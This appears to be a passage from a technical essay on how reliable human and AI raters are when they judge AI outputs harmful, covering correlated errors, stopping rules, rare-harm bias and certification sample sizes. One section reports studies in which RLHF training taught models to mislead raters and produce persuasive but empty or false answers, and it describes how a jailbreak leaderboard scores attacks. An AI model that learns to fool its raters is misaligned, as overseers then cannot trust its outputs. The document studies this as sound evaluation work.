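Kohli estimates that ten human labels count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. But the estimate draws those labels from the hundred people's answers and scores them against the majority answer of the same people. If most of them share a mistake, this method counts it as the correct answer, so the estimate leaves out the most dangerous shared errors.

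An experiment with known answers avoids this problem. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) generated 100 images for each of two tasks and asked ten online workers which colour or shape appeared most often. Workers were right about colours 83.6% of the time, and 85.0% of the time on images that another worker had got right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. These numbers imply a ρ of about 0.09 for colours and 0.10 for shapes, so ten workers give about as much information as five or six independent ones.

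Raters' errors seem to overlap far more when they check computer code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had ten students of computer science and electronic engineering judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. If the verdicts were correlated only because each tracked the truth, the correlation between them would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Assuming both figures describe the same programs, the difference implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the students' errors, so ten students would count as fewer than two independent raters.

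A pilot study suggests a reason. The students usually tried a couple of simple tests on each program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Students who test this way would all miss a program that fails only on such inputs. Neither task is much like judging harm, so a safety project can't take its value of ρ from these studies. Still, the results make it unwise to assume that people err independently.

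### What agreement can and cannot reveal

Without known answers, a project can still put an upper limit on its raters' accuracy. Xu and colleagues start from the fact that two raters *i* and *j* must agree whenever both are right:

P(i and j agree) ≥ P(both right) ≥ P(i right) × P(j right)

The second step needs a premise, that a rater is at least as likely to be right on outputs a colleague got right as on outputs in general. Averaging over all pairs then gives

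average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average includes each rater paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. If any two different raters in a group of three agree 81% of the time, average agreement is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.81)/9 = 0.873, and the raters' average accuracy can't exceed 93%. For ten raters with the same pairwise agreement, the limit is 91%.

In Jones and colleagues' study of computer-using agents, three raters split two to one on 49 of 166 runs. Pairs of raters therefore agreed 80% of the time, and the raters' average accuracy on those runs was at most 93%. For runs in general, allowing for chance in the sample raises that limit to 98% at 95% confidence, which is too high to be very useful.

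The premise fails when raters complement each other. Suppose a pharmacist and an expert on slang are each right on 60% of outputs and never wrong on the same one. They agree on only 20% of outputs, so the limit on their accuracy is the square root of 0.2, or 45%, which is below their actual 60%. Including self-agreement raises the limit to 77%, which is valid. The version with self-agreement holds whatever the correlation between raters, because the average of the squared share of raters who are right is never below the square of the average share. Xu and colleagues base their confidence scores on a tighter version that omits self-agreement and does depend on the premise. They recommend collecting a few correct answers to check their assumptions.

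Even a valid upper limit on accuracy can't show that raters are accurate. On the blind-spot outputs, two raters agree 68% of the time, so the tighter version of the limit allows an accuracy of up to 82%, but each rater is right only 20% of the time.

Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they disagree can mislead a project when they make the same mistakes. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) estimates accuracy this way and assumes independent errors, though it notes that differences in difficulty create some correlation. In the blind-spot example, two raters disagree on 19.4% of harmful outputs. If their errors were independent, each would be wrong on 11% of those outputs. Each is actually wrong on 17%, and the estimate is too low because the raters agree when they make the same mistake.

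Independence can be tested without known answers. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) counts how often three classifiers produce each of the eight possible patterns of votes. If their errors are independent, these counts determine the prevalence of each label. That prevalence is a share of a finite sample, so it must be a fraction. If the calculation gives an irrational number instead, the errors must be correlated. The paper acknowledges that the test has limited practical use, because real samples almost always contain some correlation and the test doesn't measure how much.

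### Where shared errors come from

Raters who follow the same guideline will agree even where it is wrong. If they learn from its worked example to pass any reply that contains a warning, careful raters will all pass the ceiling-light reply because of the reminder about the ladder, and the most careless rater may be the only one to object.

Difficult wording can also mislead many people in the same way. *Analyzing Privacy Policies Using Contextual Integrity Annotations* (2018) compared crowd workers' majority answers with experts' answers about who sends and receives personal information, and sorted 160 errors into four main types. Neither the length of a text nor standard readability scores strongly predicted how well workers did. Splitting long outputs may therefore do little to prevent such mistakes.

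Careless answers, like similar backgrounds, can bias a panel's verdict. Random slips tend to cancel, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned in a particular direction, so a larger panel would not simply have averaged the inconsistency away. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, though this doesn't show that the new verdicts were right.

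Sometimes all the raters lack the same information. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and tried to tell whether the AI had followed its instructions or only appeared to. The majority did not recognise any of the 15 compliant responses as compliant. The study was small and its task was deliberately hard, and these mistakes are closer to false alarms than to missed harm.

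An AI assistant can lead raters who would otherwise err independently to make the same mistakes. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on their own and adopt the assistant's answer half the time, and the assistant is wrong on one output in ten. Each rater's accuracy rises to 85%, but the accuracy of a nine-rater majority vote falls from 98.0% to 92.6%, because each rater is wrong 60% of the time on the outputs where the assistant is wrong. A project that checks only individual accuracy would conclude that the assistant had helped. Giving raters different assistants may not solve the problem, because the errors of different companies' models overlap strongly in Kohli's study. It is safer to record each rater's answer before showing them the assistant's.

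### Outputs that win approval without being right

Training can also teach an AI system to produce outputs that people find hard to judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train one model to predict people's ratings and then train the chatbot to earn high predicted ratings. If raters overlook certain flaws, the chatbot can score higher by producing answers with those flaws.

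Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long stories, giving people three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The training barely improved the models' correctness, but the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%. It rose from 47% to 70% with a different reward model, and from 30% to 48% on programming tasks.

The rise from 41% to 65% crosses one half, which reverses the effect of adding raters. Suppose every wrong answer has the average chance of approval and raters err independently. Before the training, a majority vote of three raters would approve 37% of wrong answers, and a vote of nine would approve 29%. After the training, three raters would approve 72% and nine would approve 83%.

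In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw so little of it that about 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer correctly, so it had little to gain except by sounding persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the settings with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human ratings, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

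The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a model can become better at fooling raters, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect. Later work also finds a gap between approval and honesty. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of replies got the top rating after this kind of training, a 48% increase. On one of its benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and the misleading use of true statements all became more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats such a gap as something to measure in each case, not an inevitable result of training. A safety project would therefore need to measure raters' sensitivity again on each new model, since the figure from the previous model may be too high.

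### Finding the mistakes that everyone makes

The most direct check is to plant outputs with known answers among the ones raters are judging, as Space Warps did with simulated lenses. Suppose a project plants 100 harmful outputs and five raters judge each. If sensitivity is 83% and errors are independent, the chance that all five miss even one output is about 1%. With the blind spot, all five will miss about three of the hundred. Even two such misses would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The test costs $100 at 20 cents a judgement, and the missed outputs also show which topics need different raters or a clearer policy.

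But a project can plant only harms that somebody has thought of. If it leaves out the medical cases in the example, it will measure a sensitivity of 90% and expect nine raters to find 99.9% of harmful outputs, when they will actually find only 90%. A small test also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If raters catch all 30 planted outputs, they may still be missing nearly 10% of outputs of that kind.

Recruiting raters with different expertise can remove a blind spot, provided the rule for combining judgements gives the expert's judgement enough weight. Suppose a pharmacist who catches 90% of the medical cases replaces one of five lay raters, who each catch 20%. A majority vote then finds only 17% of those cases, because the pharmacist needs two lay raters to agree. If the pharmacist's objection alone sends an output for review, the project catches at least 90% of them but must also review the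 pharmacist's false alarms.

It's worth measuring how much raters' errors differ, because people with different job titles or nationalities may still make the same ones. Even when errors differ more, accuracy may improve only slightly. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate AI models and replaced at most two members with less accurate models whose mistakes overlapped less. Their measure of diversity rose by 25% to 56%, but accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

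When a rater dissents, the project can also compare the raters' reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds where AI agents' arguments diverge and judges the evidence there. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, the system recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases on one set of maths problems and 82% on another. Maths problems have checkable steps, so the method may work less well for judgements about harm. It also needs at least one dissenter. In the medical cases, five lay raters all answer "safe" 33% of the time, whereas four lay raters and a pharmacist all do so only 4% of the time.

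An expert needs to review a random sample of unanimous labels, just as with outputs retired early as "safe". An expert who checked 30 of the 319 unanimous items in Kohli's study would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 29 errors. The sample has to be random because software that looks for suspicious labels can share the raters' mistakes. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) points out that comparing human labels with a model's predictions misses an error when both are wrong in the same way.

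An expert who finds no errors in a random sample of 100 unanimous "safe" labels can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all such labels are wrong. This assumes the expert doesn't make the same mistakes as the raters, so someone trained on the same faulty guideline is a poor choice. At ten minutes each, the reviews take about 17 hours. Two more lay judgements on each of 1,000 outputs, at a minute per judgement, would take twice as long and leave most of the shared errors uncorrected.

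## Rare harm and unequal costs of error

Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are harmful, and a project stops asking raters about an output once it is 99% sure of the label. An output that nobody has read is already 99% likely to be safe, so the project labels every output "safe" without asking anyone. Out of 10,000 labels, 9,900 are right, which matches the 99% threshold, but all 100 harmful outputs are labelled "safe".

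The label "harmful" is much harder to reach. The odds that an unread output is harmful are 1 to 99, and 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1, so the judgements must multiply the odds by 99 × 99, or 9,801. If raters are right 80% of the time, each additional judgement in the lead multiplies the odds by 4. A lead of six multiplies them by 4,096 and a lead of seven by 16,384, so "harmful" needs a lead of seven. A lead of four, which gave odds of 256 to 1 when both labels started equally likely, gives only 2.6 to 1 here.

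Real labels show the same problem. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people label 1,250 chatbot replies for four categories of harm. Of the resulting 5,000 labels, 146 were harmful, so answering "safe" every time would be right 97.1% of the time. The researchers also tested two AI models as judges, which scored 96.2% and 93.4% on a measure that also penalises the wrong degree of severity. Both models scored lower than always answering "safe" would, but they found 32% and 48% of the harmful cases. Which of the three options is best depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm.

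| Judge | Missed harms | False alarms | Cheapest if one missed harm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" every time | 146 | 0 | less than 1.6 false alarms |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | about 99 | about 74 | 1.6 to 6.9 false alarms |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 233 | more than 6.9 false alarms |

### A threshold based on cost

Let *q* be the probability that an output is harmful, given the judgements so far, and let a missed harm cost *R* times as much as a false alarm. Counting in false alarms, the label "safe" has an expected cost of *q* × *R*, and the label "harmful" has an expected cost of 1 − *q*. "Safe" is therefore the cheaper label when

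q / (1 − q) < 1 / R

If *R* is 1, this rule picks the more probable label. If *R* is 1,000, the odds of harm must fall below 1 to 1,000 before "safe" is the better choice. At 1% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 99. With raters who are right 80% of the time, a lead of one for "safe" lowers them to 1 to 396, and a lead of two lowers them to 1 to 1,584, which is enough for the label "safe". An output that no one has rated, which the 99% rule would pass, now counts as harmful until "safe" leads by two.

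This threshold gives the label with the lower expected cost once the project stops collecting judgements, but another judgement may still be worth buying. Suppose a judgement costs 20 cents, a false alarm $10 and a missed harm $10,000. When "safe" leads by two judgements, the expected cost of a missed harm is still $6.31, so it is worth paying 20 cents to reduce it.

| Rule | Harmful outputs missed | Average judgements | Average cost per output |
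|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything "safe" | 100% | 0 | $100.00 |
| Label everything "harmful" | 0% | 0 | $9.90 |
| Stop at a lead of 2 for "safe" or 6 for "harmful" | 6.2% | 3.4 | $6.93 |
| Stop at a lead of 4 for "safe" or 6 for "harmful" | 0.4% | 6.7 | $1.73 |
| Stop at a lead of 6 for either | 0.02% | 10.0 | $2.03 |

Leads of four and six give the lowest total loss under these weights. Requiring a lead of more than four for "safe" adds more loss from extra judgements than it prevents from missed harm.

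### Who sets the ratio

Every stopping rule implies a ratio of how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm, even if nobody chose one. A project that accepts "safe" at 99% confidence treats a missed harm as at most 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that limit for instructions that help someone build a weapon, but it may be too high for a mildly rude joke, so one policy can need several ratios.

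Developers usually choose the rule. A false alarm may delay their release or annoy their customers, but a missed harm may fall mainly on a user who takes the wrong dose of a painkiller. This gives developers a reason to set the ratio too low, so that missed harms count for too little relative to false alarms. An outside evaluator may have the opposite incentive, since it loses little when a harmless system fails its evaluation. The written policy should therefore state the ratio before rating starts, and people who would suffer the harm should have a say in it.

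The parties don't need to agree on an exact number. The table shows the smallest lead at which "safe" has the lower expected loss, again assuming raters are right 80% of the time.

| Cost of a missed harm, in false alarms | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

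Multiplying the ratio by four adds only one to the required lead. At 1% prevalence, any ratio between 397 and 1,583 gives a lead of two, so people who disagree by a factor of three or four may still choose the same rule. But near 99, a small change in the ratio can switch the label for unread outputs. At a ratio of 98 they count as safe, and at 100 they count as harmful until someone has judged them safe. An error in the assumed prevalence has a similar effect, and project teams often know the prevalence no better than the ratio.

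### One flag, a majority or all three

A project with a fixed panel can also favour one kind of error by how it combines the judgements. It can label an output "harmful" if any rater flags it, if a majority does, or only if everyone does. For example, suppose three independent raters, each with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, judge 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful.

| "Harmful" requires | Missed harms | False alarms | Cheapest of the three if one missed harm costs |
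|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 2.7 | 294 | more than 15 false alarms |
| Two flags | 21.6 | 3 | between 1/15 of a false alarm and 15 |
| Three flags | 65.7 | 0.01 | less than 1/15 of a false alarm |

If one missed harm is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, errors under the one-flag rule do about a seventh as much damage as errors under a majority vote. The rule also helps when raters share a blind spot. In the earlier example, where each rater caught only 20% of certain medical harms, a majority of three catches 10% of them, while at least one of the three flags 49%.

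False alarms become a problem on larger panels. With ten such raters, 9.6% of the harmless outputs, or about 950, will get at least one flag. These mistakes do less damage if a flag sends the output to an expert instead of deciding the final label. With three raters, the expert would see about 390 outputs, which would take 65 hours at ten minutes each.

Requiring everyone to agree makes sense when a false accusation is the main worry. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI models by how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract help the model would otherwise refuse. The test requests concern weapons and cyberattacks. An AI model scores each reply three times, for compliance, relevance to the attacker's goal and how much of a list of harmful details it contains. The reply counts as a successful jailbreak only if all three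 scores are high enough. Compared with the final human labels, this procedure flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of those that were.

This choice is defensible for a public ranking that names companies, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have produced more jailbreaks than they report. But a developer that used the same procedure to show that its own system was safe would miss nearly a quarter of the failures.

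### Asking again only when raters disagree

A common way to save money is to have two people judge each output and call in someone else only if they disagree. In Hu and colleagues' study, two annotators independently labelled 571 of the records, and two additional reviewers helped resolve disagreements. This method gives the same result as a majority vote among three people, but it causes problems when a project treats the resulting labels as the truth.

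Suppose two of the raters from the last example judge the 10,000 outputs, and an expert who never errs decides the disagreements. The raters split on 42 harmful and 196 harmless outputs, and the expert labels all 238 correctly. They both flag 49 harmful outputs and both pass the other nine, which are labelled harmless without further review. If the project measures its raters against the final labels, their sensitivity appears to be 77% when it is 70%, because the nine outputs that both of them missed aren't counted as harmful.

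Shared errors make this worse. In the blind-spot example, two raters both miss 7.3 of every 100 harmful outputs, whereas independent raters with the same average sensitivity would both miss only 2.9. Of those 7.3 outputs, 6.4 are medical cases, so the expert would see few of the cases that most need expert review.

Checking a random sample of the agreed labels corrects the bias, but it takes a lot of work when harm is rare. Nine harmful outputs among the 9,712 that both raters passed is fewer than one in a thousand. A sample of 500 would contain none of them 62% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the expert would have to read about 2,750 outputs, which would take about 460 hours at ten minutes each.

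Medical researchers know this problem from evaluating diagnostic tests. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference test and use a further test, called the resolver, on the patients for whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to assess a test without a perfect reference, says this method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* also gives the method as an example of how a study can become biased.

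The bias arises because researchers re-examine only the disagreements. Resolving a disagreement can turn it into an agreement, but no agreement can turn into a disagreement, so the new test can only appear to improve. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes a way to avoid this. The researchers investigated disputed specimens with further tests and reported the findings, but calculated the panel's performance from the original results.

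### How the AI Security Leaderboard reviewed its labels

Timm and colleagues used a similar review to check their automated procedure. Five members of their team labelled 600 replies, with one main label per reply, and the procedure's result differed from the human label on 84 of them. It had flagged 10 replies that a person had labelled "not jailbroken" and missed 74 that a person had labelled "jailbroken". Reviewers then labelled the 84 again without seeing the earlier answers. They reversed 18 human labels, 16 from "jailbroken" to "not jailbroken" and 2 the other way. The 516 human labels that matched the procedure's result stayed the same.

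| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 2.3% |

All three figures improved, but they were bound to once the reviewers had reversed any labels, so the improvement is no evidence that the new labels are better. If the reviewers had tossed a coin for each of the 84 replies, they would have reversed about 42 labels, and agreement would have risen to 93%. The reviewers worked blind, which is better evidence, and their 18 changes may well be corrections.

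The review also gives some evidence about the labels that nobody checked. Reviewers reversed 22% of the disputed "jailbroken" labels and 20% of the disputed "not jailbroken" labels, so neither kind was clearly less reliable. Most of the changes favoured the models because 74 of the 84 disputed labels were "jailbroken". The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, where people had labelled 5 of 100 replies "jailbroken" and the reviewers reversed all five.

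A fairly small error rate among the unchecked labels would cancel the improvement. Both the person and the procedure had passed 330 replies. If one in twenty of these was really a jailbreak, the procedure's true miss rate would be about 28%, almost exactly what it was at the start. Nobody knows whether the error rate is that high. The relabelling by Ferrao and colleagues, which also covered undisputed labels, changed 15.2% of the difficult prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Labels on ordinary replies would probably change less often.

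The ranking still holds despite this. Timm and colleagues found dozens or hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across a whole domain for some models and none for others, a gap far too wide for a few wrong labels to explain. They also published the figures from before the review, so readers can see what the review changed. The miss rate remains in doubt, and a safety claim about a single model would depend on it.

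### Why people miss more when harm is rare

So far, we have assumed that raters' sensitivity is the same however common harm is. Experiments on visual search suggest that this may be wrong. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the best-known result, from Wolfe and colleagues. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to missing more targets when targets are rare.

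In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a very large shift in how much evidence people wanted before they reported a target, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. The size of the shift may be somewhat overstated, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

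A higher threshold for answering "harmful" produces more misses. Suppose a rater's impressions of harm are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless outputs and 2 for harmful ones. A rater who answers "harmful" whenever the impression exceeds 1 misses 16% of harmful outputs and flags 16% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2 increases the misses to 50% and reduces the false alarms to 2%.

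Raising the threshold makes sense for a rater who only wants to be right as often as possible. At 1% prevalence, the best threshold for that aim is 3.3, and the rater then misses 90% of harmful outputs, much like the rule that asks nobody. If missing a harmful output is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is slightly below 0. The rater then misses under 2% of harmful outputs but flags 56% of harmless ones. Paying raters for accuracy on a stream of mostly harmless outputs therefore rewards them for setting the threshold too high.

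The shift also weakens the evidence in each "safe" answer, which divides the odds of harm by 5.3 when the threshold is 1 but by only about 2 when it is 2. At 1% prevalence and a cost ratio of 1,000, the project then needs four "safe" answers instead of two. If it keeps using the error rates from the lower threshold, it will stop asking too early.

Adding raters may not help, because they all see the same stream of items and their judgements may all shift in the same direction. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students decided whether images showed cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes among three students missed more, and votes among five and seven missed more still, as Condorcet's theorem predicts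 when people are wrong more often than right. When 25% were cancerous, larger panels reduced the misses.

Inattention may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If that is right, a second rater could catch much of what the first one missed, because people's minds probably wander at different moments.

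### Why a balanced test can mislead

Projects often test raters on sets where half the outputs are harmful, because such sets yield many examples of both kinds of error for little money. In ordinary work, where harm is rarer, a much smaller share of the raters' flags will be correct, even if they behave identically. In Timm and colleagues' sample, 41% of the replies were jailbreaks, and 96% of the automated procedure's flags were right. If 1% of the replies were jailbreaks and the error rates stayed the same, only about 25% of the flags would be right.

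If the raters also become more cautious, the measured sensitivity is wrong too. Suppose they miss 7% of harmful outputs in a balanced test and 30% in ordinary work, as in Wolfe's experiment. From the test, a project would expect a majority of three independent raters to miss 1.4% of harmful outputs, but the majority would miss 21.6%. Such an error would also lead anyone trying to certify a system to underestimate its failure rate.

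Feedback can reduce the shift. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In every version, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in practice images, for which users immediately learned the right answer. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

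The researchers also corrected the answers afterwards. Some users gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and for nine users' average probability *p* the corrected value *f* is

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The images with known answers determine α, which stretches or compresses the scale, and β, which moves every answer up or down. Users' estimates had been far too low. For example, about 75% of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% showed cancerous cells. Without balanced feedback, panels of nine who answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous images. Asking for probabilities and correcting both the individual answers and the average reduced this to about 9%, with false alarms at around 3%. Correcting only the individual answers raised the share missed to about 55%.

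Other remedies have done less well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, but they also increased false alarms.

### Where the effect failed to appear

Several experiments found no such effect when people received no feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made participants more cautious only if they learned whether each answer was right. Without feedback, the effect was absent and even slightly reversed. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results for spotting road hazards and matching unfamiliar faces. In some classification tasks, people without feedback began to count borderline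 cases as targets when targets became rarer. In a safety project, that would mean more false alarms rather than more missed harm.

Studies of blood cell identification conflict. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* found a strong shift towards caution among observers who began with feedback, and Caruso and colleagues report that across the experiments in that study the shift disappeared without feedback, for novices and experts alike. Yet the students in Epping and colleagues' reanalysis received no feedback during the main task and still missed half of the rare cells. One likely reason is that the experimenters told them before each block how many cells would be cancerous. If so, the effect depends on whether people expect harm to be rare, and feedback is just one source of that expectation.

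Raters in a safety project may form that expectation from their instructions, feedback or weeks of reading harmless replies. These experiments used images and video, so they don't show how much the same expectation would change judgements of text. Few tested targets rarer than 1%.

If a project plants harmful outputs to find shared errors, it can also use them to measure this effect, provided that raters don't know about them. Adding 100 to a stream of 10,000 raises the share of harmful outputs only from 1% to about 2%, so raters should behave much as they usually do. At 20 cents per judgement, the added outputs cost $20 per rater. A balanced test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs would cost $40 per rater and might overstate how sensitive raters are in their daily work.

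## Certifying that harmful outputs are rarer than a stated limit

Planted outputs show how much harm raters miss, which matters most when a project makes a claim about a whole system. *Certification* is the claim that a system's rate of harmful outputs is below a set limit, with a stated risk of being wrong. It takes more evidence than estimating the same rate. If raters find nothing harmful in 1,000 outputs, the natural estimate is 0%. But a system with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would also produce no harmful outputs in a sample that size 37% of the time, so the sample is weak evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

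*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a test of the hypothesis that the system is unsafe, meaning that its failure rate is at or above the limit. The project certifies the system only if it can reject that hypothesis from the data. This keeps the chance of certifying an unsafe system below a level fixed in advance, usually 5%. It does not limit the chance of refusing a safe system, so a project could meet the guarantee by refusing every system.

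Certification is also far more sensitive to biased labels. Suppose raters wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs and catch every harmful one. A system with a true failure rate of 10% then appears to fail 10.9% of the time, which hardly matters. But a system that never fails appears to fail 1% of the time, which is ten times a limit of 1 in 1,000. Judging more outputs doesn't reduce this bias.

### How many clean outputs are enough

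The simplest certificate requires a sample with no harmful outputs at all. Let α be the limit. If the true rate is exactly α, the chance that *n* independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995. A handy approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the limit.

If raters catch a harmful output with probability 0.7, they catch on average only 0.7 harmful outputs per 1,000 from a system at the limit. Replacing α with 0.7α raises the required sample to 4,279 outputs. The costs below assume one judgement per output at 20 cents each.

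| Limit | Outputs, perfect labels | Outputs, sensitivity 0.7 | Cost at sensitivity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 427 | $85 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,279 | $856 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 42,795 | $8,559 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 428,000 | about $86,000 |

Public safety tests are much smaller than the lower rows require. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight tests with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Even with perfect labels, a system that fails once in 1,000 outputs would have a 12% chance of passing the largest test with no failures. It would have a 59% chance of doing so on AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests. Finding no failures on AdvBench supports a limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, and Kaur argues that developers should report that figure instead of saying only that they saw no harm.

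The number of clean outputs needed can depend heavily on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under regulation, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. The paper describes this bound as very conservative and says it may prevent the certification of systems that are safe enough. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the usual one-sided form of the inequality would require about 1.5 million clean outputs, 500 times as many as the exact calculation.

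A zero-failure test also often fails systems that meet the limit. With 2,995 outputs and perfect labels, a system whose rate of harmful outputs is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. If the project decides beforehand to allow one harmful output, it needs about 4,740 outputs, and the system at a tenth of the limit passes 92% of the time. Adding outputs only after seeing a failure requires a different calculation.

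"95% confidence" means that the procedure certifies a system at the limit only 5% of the time, not that a certified system has a 95% chance of being safe. Suppose half of the systems that developers submit are exactly at the limit and the other half are at half the limit. The zero-failure test certifies 5% of the first group and 22% of the second, so about 18% of the certified systems are at the limit. Kaur therefore also calculates how far a clean result should shift a regulator's belief between two such rates. If the regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it needs 9,204 clean outputs to justify release.

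### Surveys that demonstrate freedom from disease

Veterinary authorities face the same problem when a country wants to show that its animals are free from an infection. They usually start with the hypothesis that the disease is present at or above a chosen low rate, called the *design prevalence* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). If a survey finds no cases, they can reject this hypothesis.

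Early surveys to show freedom from disease usually assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, considered those assumptions almost always invalid, and veterinary formulas now routinely allow for missed infections. In the European Food Safety Authority's *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, which covers a tapeworm, one country needed 383 samples for a design prevalence of 1%, a test sensitivity of 0.78 and 95% confidence. The authority doubted the sensitivity and repeated the calculation with 0.76, which gave 393. Both sample sizes match the zero-failure formula exactly. The country had collected 696 samples, enough under either sensitivity.

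In other surveys, the sensitivity is much less certain. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* sets a sample of 106 herds for a design prevalence of 3.5%, assuming that the test detects 80% of infections. The test had detected 83% under experimental conditions and 75% to 80% in later field trials, but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. At 59%, a survey of 106 herds that finds no infection gives 89% confidence that prevalence is below 3.5%, and reaching 95% would take 144 herds. A safety project that takes its sensitivity from a balanced test of raters could likewise overstate its confidence.

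The required sample hardly depends on the size of a large population. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US agriculture department, explains that a fixed percentage of a larger herd is a larger number of infected animals. Similarly, a chatbot that will give a billion replies needs no larger sample than one that will give a million. But at the limit of 1 in 1,000, a billion replies will include a million harmful ones, while a million replies will include a thousand. The limit therefore has to reflect how widely people will use the system.

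A clean sample can show that harmful outputs are rarer than the limit, but not that the system never produces them. Disease surveys can sometimes support that stronger conclusion. The European authority's *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, explains that the design prevalence rests on the idea that an infection, if present at all, affects more than a certain share of the population. For a disease that spreads quickly, this can justify moving from "below 1%" to "absent". Harmful outputs don't spread from one to another, so a system can keep producing them at a rate of one in 50,000 indefinitely.

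### What false alarms do to the test

So far we have assumed that raters flag only harmful outputs. If they also flag harmless ones, even a perfectly safe system will get flags, and a test that allows none becomes useless. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance that 4,279 harmless outputs all go unflagged is practically zero.

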